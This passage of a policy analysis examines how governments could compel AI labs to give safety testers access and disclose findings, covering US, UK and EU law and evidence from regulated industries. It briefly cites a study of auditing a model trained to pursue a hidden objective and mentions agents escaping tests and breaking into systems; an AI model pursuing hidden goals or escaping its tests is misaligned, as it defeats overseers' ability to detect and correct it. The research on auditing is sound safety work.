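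A duty to report how much computing power a lab used to train a model would probably pass this test, but a duty to assess whether the model threatens humanity is less likely to. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*. One law required social media companies to explain how they dealt with categories such as hate speech, and the other required online services to report on how they might expose children to harmful material. The court thought that both probably compelled opinions. A lab could make the same argument against a compulsory report on catastrophic risk, though a judge might treat weapons and hacking differently from lawful posts on a website.

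A law that required only access would be easier to defend, because the lab would not have to say anything. An order forbidding the lab to publish a model's weights would raise the separate question of whether weights are protected speech. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are.

US law differs from European law on two other settled points. American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a lab could not refuse to answer a question on the grounds that the answer would admit a violation. *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) protects confidential legal advice given by a company's in-house lawyers, which the EU courts refused to protect in *Akzo*. Investigators in both systems can still obtain the underlying facts and test results.

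### California and New York

Two states have passed laws on frontier models while Congress debates one. Both rely on disclosure:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main targets | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year | Similar |
| What labs publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Similar |
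| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Generally 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| State's right to test a model | None | None |

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also send the state regular summaries of the dangers from using its models internally. It must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require it to use any. It may remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes the kind of material removed and keeps the full version for five years.

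An attorney general who suspected a violation could subpoena documents, but neither law gives state officials access to a model for testing. A state would learn what a lab chose to look for and what it reported finding. State scientists could not check whether the lab had missed something.

### What the British agreements bind labs to

The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The memoranda set out plans to cooperate, including on safety research, but are not legally binding. The detailed terms of individual tests are not public. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic broke no enforceable promise when it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September.

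Confidentiality terms are probably more binding than promises of access, since a lab would face no legal consequences for failing to provide its next model. A lab that gives UK AISI secret information can ask for a non-disclosure agreement, and even without one, English courts can stop someone from misusing information they received in confidence. The government would therefore face legal consequences for revealing a lab's secrets.

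In February 2024 the institute said that it would publish selected test results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Formally, the government chooses which findings to publish, but the institute shares its results with the lab first, and the lab can object that a passage reveals a secret. The public doesn't know whether any agreement also gives a lab a veto. A journalist could request the results under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can often refuse if disclosure would breach a confidence, damage commercial interests or harm national security.

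### Whether a British statute could already compel access

Several British authorities can demand information from technology companies, but Parliament gave them these powers for other purposes:

- **Online Safety Act 2023.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, can make a service run a test and let officials watch remotely. The Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web. Ofcom can use the power only to enforce that Act's duties, which mainly concern illegal content and the protection of children.
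- **National Security and Investment Act 2021.** Ministers can demand information and impose conditions when someone acquires control of a company or asset in a sensitive field, including AI. Launching a model is not an acquisition.
- **Investigatory Powers Act 2016.** Ministers can order a telecommunications operator to take steps that national security requires. Parliament defined such operators broadly, and an AI service that carries users' messages might qualify. It would be a considerable stretch to use this power for routine safety tests.

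The data-protection and competition authorities can also inspect systems within their own fields. None of these laws gives UK AISI a right to a model, or gives any authority a general right to test frontier models before release. The clause the government has proposed for its cyber bill would come closer to giving such a right, but is not yet law.

A new British statute would also have to say plainly that it applied to foreign companies. In *KBR v Serious Fraud Office* (2021), an investigator had demanded documents that an American company held abroad. The company had no fixed place of business in Britain, though its British subsidiary was under investigation. The UK Supreme Court held the demand unlawful because Parliament had not extended the law to a foreign company in that position. A lab whose models and records are in California would make the same argument against a vaguely worded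 access law.

If Parliament did use clear words, a lab would have fewer constitutional defences than in the United States. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with human rights, including the protection of property, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament changes it. The lab could still ask a judge to decide whether officials had exceeded their powers under the Act.

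### Refusals that no inspection law prevents

If Britain or the United States required labs by law to give testers a model 30 days before launch, a lab could keep a model from the testers by not launching it. The lab could still use that model to write code and run experiments, and submit a weaker one for testing and sale. This would protect the public from misuse of the stronger model, but not from accidents during the lab's own work. Even if the law also covered training and internal use, officials would need a way to learn that the model existed.

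A lab could also launch its product everywhere except in the country that demanded the test. Governments can set conditions for selling a product, but they rarely force a company to sell one. A threat to withhold a product is much more credible against Britain than against the United States, for the reasons Narayan gave MPs.

The easiest way for a lab to refuse is to comply as narrowly as possible. If the law required only that testers have access to "the model", a lab could offer a slow connection to the customer version, with its filters on and its reasoning hidden. Legislators could prevent much of this by copying the EU's detailed rules and adding a right to test without safeguards. A law that makes a lab volunteer the prompts that worried its engineers is much harder to write.

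## Whether enforcement powers reduce candour: evidence from other regulated fields

No law can list everything a lab's engineers might notice, so even a powerful regulator depends partly on what labs choose to tell it. Nobody has measured whether AI labs become less candid when they deal with a body that can punish them. But factories, nursing homes and price-fixing cartels have dealt with such bodies for decades, and researchers have studied what they report, hide and correct.

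### Why a firm might cooperate with an inspector

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, treats a firm and its inspectors as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by exploiting the other but both lose if both try. His example is a Californian factory that has to cut its air pollution. The firm can comply or evade. The agency can be flexible and accept any method that works, or be strict and insist on the letter of the law. The table gives the firm's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution.

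| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Scholz based the $2 million and $3 million outcomes loosely on two real cases and invented the other two outcomes. If the firm and the agency met only once, the firm would evade and the agency would be strict, although both would prefer that the firm comply and the agency be flexible. If they keep meeting, the agency can use a tit for tat strategy. The agency starts out flexible, becomes strict with a firm that evaded last time, and relaxes again once the firm complies.

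Whether this works depends on how much the firm cares about the next round. Let *w* be the value today of a dollar in that round. A firm that evades once saves $1 million now, but returning to compliance under a strict agency costs it an extra $2 million in the next round. Evasion therefore loses money if *w* is above 0.5. Scholz puts *w* at 0.8 for a company whose capital costs 20% a year.

Slow detection weakens the firm's incentive to comply. If the agency takes two years to notice evasion, *w* falls to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If it takes four years, *w* is about 0.41 and the firm does better by cheating.

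AI labs are a promising case for this kind of cooperation in one respect. Scholz cites a count of 1,515 workplaces per inspector at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and 63 at California's milk and dairy division, which had a more cooperative reputation. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff for a few labs, so the two sides can get to know each other well. But *w* also depends on whether a firm expects to deal with officials again. A lab that thinks its next model will decide the race with its rivals has little reason to care how officials treat it afterwards.

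Tit for tat also lets a firm gain from cheating once before the agency responds. That is tolerable when the harm is 50 tons of pollution, but much less so when a model could help someone start a pandemic.

Scholz also worries that an agency could exploit cooperative firms by continually raising its demands. The firms could stop it only by resisting together, which is hard in a large industry because each firm would rather leave the fight to others. A small group of labs could coordinate more easily, which would protect them from an unreasonable regulator but would also help them agree to say little.

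Officials can be guarded as well. In the Californian case that went well, the company reported its progress in formal letters, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone, because it was tolerating a method that the rules did not strictly allow. An AI regulator that wants engineers to be candid may likewise need legal permission to be flexible, or its own staff will avoid putting anything in writing.

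### Persuasion backed by sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, also recommend tit for tat, but they don't assume that firms care only about money. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspectors in industries including coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He found that the same manager could be greedy one day and conscientious the next. Punishing such managers at the first opportunity destroys their goodwill, but relying on persuasion alone lets them take advantage of the regulator when they are being greedy.

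*Responsive Regulation*, by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion, then moves up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence if the firm keeps refusing to comply. Persuasion should settle most cases, because the firm knows that harsher sanctions can follow. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom use it, and firms know this. A testing body whose only sanction was blocking a launch would have this problem. The AI Office's powers, which range from asking questions to ordering a recall, are closer to a pyramid, while UK AISI can only use persuasion.

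Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always try to cheat, and the other 75% would obey as long as the government credibly threatened the cheats (cited in Scholz; Ayres and Braithwaite). If labs were similar, enforcement powers against the worst of them would make most of the others more cooperative. But this was one official's impression of a whole economy, and there are only about six frontier labs, so one determined cheat could do most of the damage.

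An enforcement pyramid also requires a government that is able to escalate. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation* that poor countries struggle to do this against powerful corporations, and he suggests that they build networks to help. Britain is rich, but it has a similar problem with American labs that could withdraw their products, so it might need the EU or the United States to back up its threats. Braithwaite also wants third parties involved, to stop money from corrupting the regulator. That is hard to arrange in AI testing because many findings are too dangerous to share widely.

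### When disclosure pays

A regulator can also encourage candour by charging firms less if they report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this can save enforcement costs without weakening deterrence if firms that confess pay slightly less than the average fine they would face by staying quiet. In the earlier example of a £50 million fine and a 30% chance of detection, that would be just under £15 million. Breaking the rules would cost a firm about as much on average as before, but the authority would not have to search for firms that confessed, and those firms would pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

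This works well for fines, which can be any size, but less well for a power to block a model. If a lab reveals that its model can help someone make a nerve agent, officials can reduce the fine by 70%, but they can't sensibly reward the disclosure by accepting some of the danger. The lab therefore has to consider how disclosure will affect its launch.

The earlier inequality, *H* + *pF* > *qD*, can be adapted to this case. Leave out *H*, the value of the testers' help, and let *b* be the chance that disclosure leads to a block and *B* the cost of a block to the lab. As before, *p* is the chance that officials discover a concealed finding and *F* is the fine. A lab caught concealing something now has its model blocked too, so it does better by disclosing when

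*bB* < *p*(*F* + *B*).

In an invented example, a lab has a turnover of €20 billion, so the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. A block would cost the lab €500 million, and disclosure carries a 30% chance of one, so disclosing costs €150 million on average. Concealing costs *p* times €1.1 billion (the fine plus the block), where *p* is the chance of being caught. The lab does better by disclosing only if *p* is above 13.6%.

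Now suppose officials promise leniency to labs that disclose a fault. They usually let such a lab fix it and launch on time, so *b* falls to 10%. Disclosure then costs only €50 million on average, and the threshold for *p* falls to 4.5%.

| Chance that officials discover concealment | Average cost of concealing | Best choice if *b* is 30% | Best choice if *b* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €33 million | Conceal | Conceal |
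| 10% | €110 million | Conceal | Disclose |
| 20% | €220 million | Disclose | Disclose |

A lab loses nothing by disclosing a finding to a body that has no powers. If the government gives that body the power to block and fine, but its testers would discover only one concealed finding in ten, the lab in this example saves €40 million by concealing the finding. If they would discover one in five, it saves €70 million by disclosing it. Enforcement powers can therefore reduce candour when testers lack the skill to detect concealment.

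Larger fines are a poor substitute for leniency here. Doubling the fine to €1.2 billion would lower the threshold only from 13.6% to 8.8%. Lowering it to 4.5% without leniency would require a fine of €2.8 billion, or 14% of the lab's turnover.

The model assumes that the lab cares only about money, knows the probabilities and places no value on the testers' help. It leaves out lawsuits and damage to the lab's reputation. It also assumes that a block costs the same whenever it comes, which is doubtful because AI models become obsolete quickly. If a block after a year cost the lab only €100 million, the threshold would rise from 13.6% to 21%. With the original costs, *p* would have to be above 45% for the worst findings, where *b* is close to 1.

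Labs can also lower *p* themselves. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) describes how a polluting firm can invest in being hard to inspect, for instance by building a clean but useless section of its plant to show inspectors. A lab could keep worrying results out of its written records or split them between teams. The larger the possible fine, the more a dishonest lab would spend on hiding such results.

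A lab could also avoid tests that might produce bad news, so a duty to disclose must be paired with a duty to test and some standard for how hard the lab must try.

There is a little evidence on how well testers can find what someone has hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, did not. One model and four teams are too few to estimate *p* reliably, but the experiment suggests that access to weights and training data raises *p*. A right of access could therefore make labs more candid even if the testing body has no power to block a launch.

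### When fines backfire

The best-known evidence that penalties can make people behave worse comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tracked how many parents collected their children late at ten centres over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels (less than $3) for being at least ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

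The centres that introduced the fine averaged eight late pick-ups a week before it, about 16 during it, and about 19 after they dropped it in week 17. The centres without a fine went from ten a week to about nine, then eight.

People often take this to show that a fine turns a moral duty into a service one can buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on information. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have expelled their child. Parents inferred from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still believed this after the centres dropped the fine.

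Labs could learn the same lesson from a small, published penalty. The $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 is 0.005% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion a year, while the Haifa fine was about 0.7% of the monthly fee for one child. A lab that now fears a vague but serious reaction from the government might find a definite price reassuring.

Later evidence suggests that the result depends on the kind of fine. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation in an online survey and asked people how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less when there was a fine. But people may be wrong about what they would do, so the survey can't refute the evidence of what parents actually did.

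Deschamps and Pénin (2014) provide better evidence in *La construction d'une sanction*, a study of the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. This resembled an enforcement pyramid, and parents could not assume that a small fine was the worst penalty. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall in late pick-ups.

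These studies are better evidence about obedience than about candour. A teacher always knows when a parent is late, whereas a regulator may never learn what a lab's staff found. The studies give lawmakers a reason to link fines to turnover and keep a stronger sanction in reserve, but they don't show whether a lab would hide its test results from a body with those powers.

### What inspections change

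Inspections affect a firm's behaviour even if the firm volunteers nothing. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

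The drop in reported injuries probably reflects safer workplaces rather than frightened employers reporting less. If employers had mainly hidden minor injuries, the average cost of those they still reported would have risen, but the two figures imply that it fell by about 19%. Hiding serious injuries would have lowered the average, but those are hard to hide.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random. The programme concentrated on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They think OSHA could have prevented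 about twice as many by choosing workplaces better.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a random half of 960 industrial plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections went to plants at random and found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator targeted itself. The regulator mostly kept its severe penalties for extreme polluters, so many of the extra visits had no consequences. The researchers estimate that targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

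Random selection is less important for AI, because a testing body can examine every frontier model. The Gujarat result is more relevant as a warning that a right of access may change little if testers examine the wrong abilities, or if labs learn that officials rarely act on what they find.

Penalties can also influence firms that have done nothing wrong. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and found that when a regulator fined one plant, others in the same jurisdiction responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. They estimated that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. A fine against one AI lab would get far more publicity than a fine against a mill, so other labs would certainly notice. They might respond by making their models safer, or by having their lawyers read every email to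 the testers. Mills have less opportunity to limit what regulators learn, because American mills must regularly report their discharges and inspectors can sample the water.

All these regulators could check what firms told them against physical evidence, such as a broken arm or smoke from a chimney. Officials can't yet check labs' claims about the worst AI harms this way, because those harms have not happened. If a lab says its model can't help a terrorist and no attack follows, the lab may have been right, or no terrorist may have tried. Officials have to judge the lab's honesty from other tests, so mistakes and lies may go unnoticed for longer than they would in a factory.

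### When auditors have a reason to tell the truth

The clearest experiment on honest reporting also comes from Gujarat, where the state required polluting plants to hire private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on this system. They found that under the existing rules, which let each plant choose and pay its own auditor, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% actually did.

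The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
3. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

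Random assignment makes this strong evidence that auditors respond to who pays them and who checks their work. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The lesson probably applies to the private evaluators whom AI labs choose and pay. However, a pollution measurement is easier to repeat than an AI evaluation, where two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one wrote better prompts. A repeat evaluation with a different result could therefore make an honest evaluator look careless or let a dishonest one blame the method.

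The auditors in Gujarat also had to take and record a measurement. The experiment shows how to get a truthful answer to a question that the regulator already knows to ask. It is weaker evidence of whether a lab will mention a danger that nobody has thought to measure.

### Firms that report themselves

The closest parallel to a candid AI lab is a firm that tells the regulator about its own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has encouraged such reporting since 1995 through its Audit Policy. A firm that finds a violation, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The firm must normally find the violation before the government does, and the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm.

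Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to use the policy to report themselves if the authorities had recently taken enforcement measures against them. They were also more likely to do so if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. In this setting, pressure from a regulator was associated with more disclosure, as the model predicts when firms think the regulator might catch them.

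The study compared facilities without random assignment. Agencies tend to inspect plants they suspect, and those plants may have more violations to report. An inspector might also point out a kind of violation that the firm then looks for elsewhere. Short and Toffel could adjust for recorded differences, but not for everything the inspectors knew. In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that firms that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance, which suggests that many were doing more than trying to please officials.

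*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that firms disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Counting reports could therefore easily mislead an AI regulator about a lab's candour, since the lab might report dozens of weak filters but not an ability that would delay its launch.

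Leniency has been more successful at exposing serious wrongdoing by cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first member to confess, if it came forward before an investigation began. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed 20 years of cartel cases spanning the change and estimated that leniency led to 59% fewer new cartels and a 62% higher rate of detection.

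Nobody can count undetected cartels, so Miller inferred these figures from the timing of discoveries. If leniency works, discoveries should jump when it begins, as existing cartels confess, and then fall below the old level because fewer new cartels form. The American cases followed this pattern, though the exact percentages depend on his model of how cartels behave.

Cartel members confess partly because they are afraid that another member will confess first. A lab that hides its own test results has no partner to fear, so leniency alone would put less pressure on it. But its employees and outside evaluators know what it found, and protecting those who speak up could give the lab a similar reason to report first. When one technique defeats the safeguards of several labs' models, offering leniency only to the first lab to report it would make each lab worry that a competitor would report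 first.

### A study of candour in AI testing

Suppose labs told UK AISI about fewer dangers after it gained enforcement powers. They might be hiding more, or their models might have become safer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know what the labs knew. A government could find out with an experiment like this:

1. Each participating lab records every serious safety finding, with the date, in a sealed file held by a neutral organisation.
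2. Before testing begins on a new model, a random draw decides which rules apply to it. Under one set of rules, the testing body may pass what the lab tells it to a regulator that can fine the lab or block the launch. Under the other, an information firewall prevents this.
3. Both sets of rules give testers the same access, staff and time, and both let officials act on an imminent danger.
4. A year after launch, researchers open the file and calculate what share of the serious findings the lab had disclosed before launch.

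A dishonest lab could also leave a finding out of the sealed file. Evaluators embedded in the lab could check a random sample of its raw test logs against the file, and the lab would face a heavy penalty for omissions under either set of rules. Knowing about the file might make labs more candid, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much they ordinarily conceal.

The small number of labs is a bigger problem. If labs disclosed 80% of findings behind the firewall and 60% without it, researchers would need about 80 findings in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. If five labs each launched four models a year, with two serious findings per model, it would take four years to collect those 160 findings. It would actually take longer, because findings from the same lab tend to resemble each other. By then both the models and the tests would have changed a great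 deal.

Researchers could measure the testers' skill much sooner by asking labs to plant faults in copies of their models and counting how many the testing body found, as Marks and colleagues did on a small scale. This would give a rough value for *p*, although a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a real one that a lab wants to hide. In the worked example, where the threshold is 13.6%, adding a power to block launches would give labs a reason to keep quiet if the body found 5% of planted faults, but not if it found half. If labs still disclosed less to the more skilled body than to one behind a firewall, they would be responding to something the model leaves out, such as a fear of leaks or lawsuits.

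## Conflicts with data-protection and product-safety authorities

A lab that has satisfied an AI safety body may still have to deal with other regulators. A privacy authority can object to the data that went into its model, and a product-safety authority can recall a harmful app built on the model. The EU has detailed law on AI safety, privacy and product safety, so it is the best place to see how these authorities' decisions can conflict.

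### Privacy law still applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people, and national privacy authorities enforce it. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force with two narrow exceptions. One lets developers use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The other lets them reuse personal data in certain public-interest projects that officials supervise.

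The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, extended the bias exception from high-risk systems to AI systems and models in general. No similar exception covers tests of hacking or weapons abilities, so a lab that needs personal data for those tests must justify using it under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

A good result from the AI Office is therefore no defence against a privacy complaint. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities may take into account a formal declaration that a high-risk system complies with data-protection law, but need not accept it as proof.

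Privacy law also applies earlier than the AI Act. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is labs' best argument that it doesn't cover the summer's hacking incidents. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so if it covers the lab and an agent escapes from a test and copies a company's customer records, a privacy authority might be able to investigate when the AI Office could not.

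### Models trained on unlawful data

In September 2024, Ireland's privacy authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) what should happen to a model trained on personal data that the developer had no right to use. The answer depends largely on whether the data is still in the model, because models can memorise parts of their training data. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant.

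Suppose a lab copies millions of posts from a patients' forum without a legal basis and trains a model on them. Under Opinion 28/2024, there are three possibilities:

- The model retains personal data and the lab deploys it. Authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the deployment unlawful too. If they order the lab to delete the data, it can't go on using that data in the model.
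- The model retains personal data and a hospital deploys it. The hospital should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or privacy authority had found a breach. It would have little excuse for ignoring a public ruling against the lab.
- The lab makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, though it still applies to whatever personal data users type in. The authorities can also still punish the lab for the training.

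The authorities can fine the lab, restrict its use of the data, or make it delete the unlawful part of its dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, but only if this is proportionate. They may consider how serious the breach was, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the lab could retrain the model instead.

One objection to the third possibility is that it lets a lab profit from breaking the law. The lab could train on the forum posts, remove any trace of individual patients and keep the medical knowledge. Whether this is profitable depends on the fine. The EDPB's position makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from exposure, but less so if the aim is to stop labs from taking the data at all.

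Safety tests could also provide evidence against a lab. Testers who have the weights, or a version without safeguards, may extract personal data that an ordinary customer would never see. A lab that has claimed its model is anonymous may worry about privacy authorities learning of the result. The Omnibus addresses part of this problem. It gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, but the Office may use information it collects with those powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. A privacy authority can still ask the lab the same questions itself.

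### Orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, has been the most willing to restrict AI services. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante issued an emergency order ten days later, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, age checks, and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

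The penalty took much longer, and the Court of Rome later annulled it. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first for generative AI under the GDPR. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, the Garante accused OpenAI of training its models without a legal basis, failing to report the March 2023 breach and failing to check users' ages, among other things. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

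OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, after considering only one of them. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court held Italy had no competence to decide the case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the breach, but it had opened one in Ireland by the time the Garante imposed the fine.

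Three years after the breach, the court had not decided whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "one fine, zero survivors". That count omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot.

The Garante's other well-known order concerned the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected. The companies running the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. In June 2025 Berlin's privacy commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal because it sent users' data to China.

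DeepSeek couldn't easily use the argument that worked for OpenAI, because a company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority and must deal with each country separately. But such a company may also have no staff or assets in the EU for an authority to pursue, and a privacy order can't recall the weights DeepSeek has already published.

The Italian cases suggest that privacy authorities are better at imposing temporary restrictions than final penalties. The emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, while the fine had no effect. The Rome ruling may not prevent another emergency order, because the GDPR lets any national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

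### Logs that investigators want kept

Safety investigators want labs to keep detailed records, but the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The two aims conflict most when a fault is rare. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation in 100,000. Investigators would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, and nearly all would be private discussions of people's health that don't contain the fault.

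Agent logs raise a similar problem. When an agent breaks into a company's systems during a test, the log may contain the names and messages of the company's customers. Investigators need the log to understand the attack, but the customers would be safer if the lab deleted it.

Under Article 75a of the AI Act, added by the Omnibus, the AI Office can order a company under its supervision to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Article 78, however, requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it when they have finished with it. The AI Office can comply with both articles by specifying which logs the company must keep and until when, but it could not easily justify an order to keep everything indefinitely.

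A lab that receives a lawful order to retain a conversation is in a fairly strong position to refuse if a user asks it to delete it. The GDPR allows companies to process data when the law requires it, and its right to deletion excludes data that a company is legally required to keep. A lab that keeps the same conversation because UK AISI or CAISI made a non-binding request has no such obligation, so it would have to show that its interest in safety outweighs the user's privacy. Health data needs an additional justification. A testing body with legal powers could find it easier to get information, because its orders would protect the lab from privacy claims.

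The lab would have a harder problem if a privacy authority ordered it to delete the logs while the AI Office ordered it to keep them. Neither law specifies which order takes priority. The best solution is usually for the privacy authority to restrict how the data is used instead, which the GDPR also allows. The lab would store the logs securely, remove names where possible and let only the investigators use them.

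Deleting or retraining a model can destroy evidence. After a serious incident, Article 73 of the EU AI Act forbids the provider of a high-risk system to alter it in a way that could affect an investigation without first informing the authorities. If a privacy authority orders retraining, the provider should therefore tell the safety investigators before it complies, since they may want a copy of the original model.

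### Who supervises an AI product

The AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are the finished products that people use. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on the EU market, supervise most systems under Article 74, but the AI Office supervises some under Article 75.

| What the authority supervises | Who does it |
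|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A lab's own app, built on its own model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI in a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Another company's app, built on the lab's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A medical device with AI in it, whoever makes it | Normally the national medical-device authority |
| A high-risk system that a bank uses in its financial services | Normally the national financial supervisor |
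| High-risk systems for policing, borders and justice | The national privacy authority or a similarly independent body |

Before the Omnibus, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the model. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to systems and models developed by different companies in the same group, so a lab can't change regulators by putting its app in a subsidiary. The power now also covers AI in the largest online platforms. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office now report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to a national authority. These changes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

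The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that legislators wanted to avoid overlaps and inconsistent enforcement. They still left responsibility with national authorities where specific sectoral supervision existed. These exceptions cover products under EU product law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

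The authorities have several duties to help one another:

1. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will.
2. A national authority may be unable to finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the underlying model. It can then ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.
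3. Before the AI Office restricts or recalls a system, it must notify the national authority for that market.

Four months is a long time for a dangerous chatbot to stay on sale. The AI Office can act sooner, but if it doesn't, a national authority can't use the AI Act to take over and would need a power under another law.

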